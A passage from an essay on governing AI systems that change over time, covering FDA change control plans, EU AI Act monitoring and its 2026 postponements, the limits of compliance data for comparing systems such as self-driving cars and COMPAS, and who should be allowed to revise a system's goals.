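### How regulators treat systems that change

Regulators are accustomed to approving finished products, but the makers of AI systems may want to retrain them every few months. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, addresses this problem with predetermined change control plans. Congress gave the agency explicit authority to approve these plans in December 2022. In its plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make to a device, how it will develop and test each one, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan together with the device, the manufacturer can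 make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

The plan mainly covers the model. A manufacturer of software that marks growths during colonoscopies could get advance approval to retrain it on images from a new camera, provided tests show that the retrained model still finds enough growths. Those tests would not show whether doctors search less carefully on days when they don't have the software. The manufacturer could also study how doctors work, but it could meet its targets for the retrained model without doing so.

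The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that score applicants for credit, to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime. A system also needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider planned and documented in advance do not count as substantial modifications.

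Lawmakers have since postponed much of this. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The new dates for high-risk systems come from the European Parliament, the earlier date for monitoring from Digital Policy Alert's timeline, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement*, and the other dates from the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

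| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Duties to monitor high-risk systems in use and report serious incidents |
| 2 December 2026 | A new ban on AI systems for making sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Obligations for AI safety components in products covered by other EU laws |
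| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The first date matters less than it seems to, because the postponement covers the sections of the Act that classify systems as high-risk and set their requirements, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* shows. Until December 2027, providers therefore seem to have a duty to monitor their systems but few requirements to check them against. The Omnibus also replaces a planned standard template for monitoring with guidance from the European Commission, according to the legislative alert service BILL. This may make it easier for providers to design monitoring that suits a particular practice, but harder for outsiders to compare the results.

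Monitoring under the EU AI Act can cover more of the practice than an FDA plan usually does, because providers can use data from the organisations that run their systems and, where relevant, must analyse how a system interacts with other AI systems. But the purpose of this monitoring is to establish whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, and only a change to the system can be a substantial modification, which requires a new assessment. If every applicant learned how to fool an unchanged credit model, the bank's losses could double without triggering one.

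The rule for older systems has the same gap. Unless it is intended for public authorities, a high-risk system already on the market when the obligations begin comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. A provider could therefore avoid the obligations by leaving an outdated model unchanged, which is the opposite of what Lehman would have advised.

The new ban depends more on what people do with a system. It applies even to a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Those safeguards must include correcting misuse that the provider observes or that people report, including ways around earlier protections. A provider may therefore have to change a generator in June that was acceptable in January, because users have found a way around its safeguards.

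### Data collected for another purpose

Rules like these produce a lot of data, but the data are often unsuitable for judging which systems are best. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows why, using self-driving cars as an example. California required companies testing these cars to report how far they drove and how often the automated system disengaged. But companies chose their own routes, vehicles and conditions, and the reports left out tests on private roads and in other states. A company that tested on difficult streets could therefore look worse than one that stayed on easy ones.

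American crash reports also omit the distance driven, and several may describe the same crash. A company that reports 30 crashes over 6 million miles has half the crash rate of one that reports 10 over 1 million, but without the mileage, the first company looks more dangerous. Even with the mileage, the comparison is fair only if both companies drove on similar roads.

Lin and colleagues cite a better comparison, a study that compared crashes over 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's cars without a human driver with estimates for human drivers. Waymo was involved in the analysis and had the detailed mileage records required for it. The organisation with the best data about a system usually also has an interest in the result, so Lin and colleagues ask for open methods and, where possible, independent replication. Measuring rare harms takes far more data. If human drivers have about one fatal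 crash per 100 million miles, a company's cars would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash for it to be 95 percent confident that their rate was lower.

Most of what a fair comparison needs must be in place before launch. The operator must define which events count, record how many opportunities each had to occur, and choose what to compare the system with. It should store the model version behind every decision and note which cases it randomly left out, because nobody can reconstruct these records later. It must also decide what outsiders can see. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that internal teams can usually inspect everything, while independent researchers can often only try inputs and look at the outputs.

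People should agree on the standard beforehand too. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica objected that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. Its developer replied that a given score meant the same chance of reoffending in both groups. Both claims can be true of the same data. Suppose that 60 percent of people with a high score and 20 percent with a low score reoffend, whatever their group. If half of one group and a fifth of another get high scores, the program wrongly labels as high-risk 33 percent of the people in the first group who do not reoffend, and 11 percent in the second. An auditor can calculate these error rates, but somebody else has to decide which kind of fairness the courts should pursue.

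### Who may change the goal

An engineer can reasonably decide to retrain a model that has become less accurate. But the people responsible for a practice should decide its goals, such as what fairness means in a court or whether a college should test unaided writing. The software's supplier is poorly placed to decide these because it may prefer whichever goal its product already meets.

Basir (2026), in *AI Social Responsibility as Reachability*, defines governance as deciding who may modify a system, under what conditions and by which procedures. Basir argues that reactive oversight cannot guarantee that a system will never enter an unacceptable state it is able to reach, so designers should make such states impossible to reach. That is right about guarantees, though reactive oversight can still make bad outcomes rarer or shorter. The argument also relies on a fixed boundary between acceptable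 and unacceptable states. If people's views about the boundary change, somebody needs the authority to move it, preferably by a slower procedure than the one for retraining the system.

Collingridge wanted interest groups to share power, each with a veto. Genus and Stirling object that he did not explain how to decide who is affected, or how to give people influence when others are much more powerful. A veto would have given the clerks whom the Canadian hospital left out a say in developing its scheduling program, but it would also let any group that benefits from an outdated goal block changes to that goal.

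A serious objection to making goals easy to revise is that nobody can hold managers to account if they can replace any target they miss. Suppose a hospital promises that patients will wait less than 12 weeks on average, and the average rises to 15. The managers then announce that what really matters is treating urgent cases within four weeks, which they already do. The new goal may well be better, but switching to it lets the managers avoid answering for the longer waits.

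If the hospital keeps a bad target forever, its managers will be accountable for something patients no longer want. It could instead require someone other than the managers to approve a new goal, publish the reasons, and report results against both goals for a year or two. This takes time, and staff have to work towards two goals for a while.

Revising a system very often makes the effect of each version hard to measure, even when everyone is honest. If the clinic that phones its patients changed its program every month, each version would have only about 83 patients in the hold-out. The margin of error would be about 10 missed appointments per 100 patients, as large as the effect of the calls, so the clinic could seldom show whether a particular version had worked.
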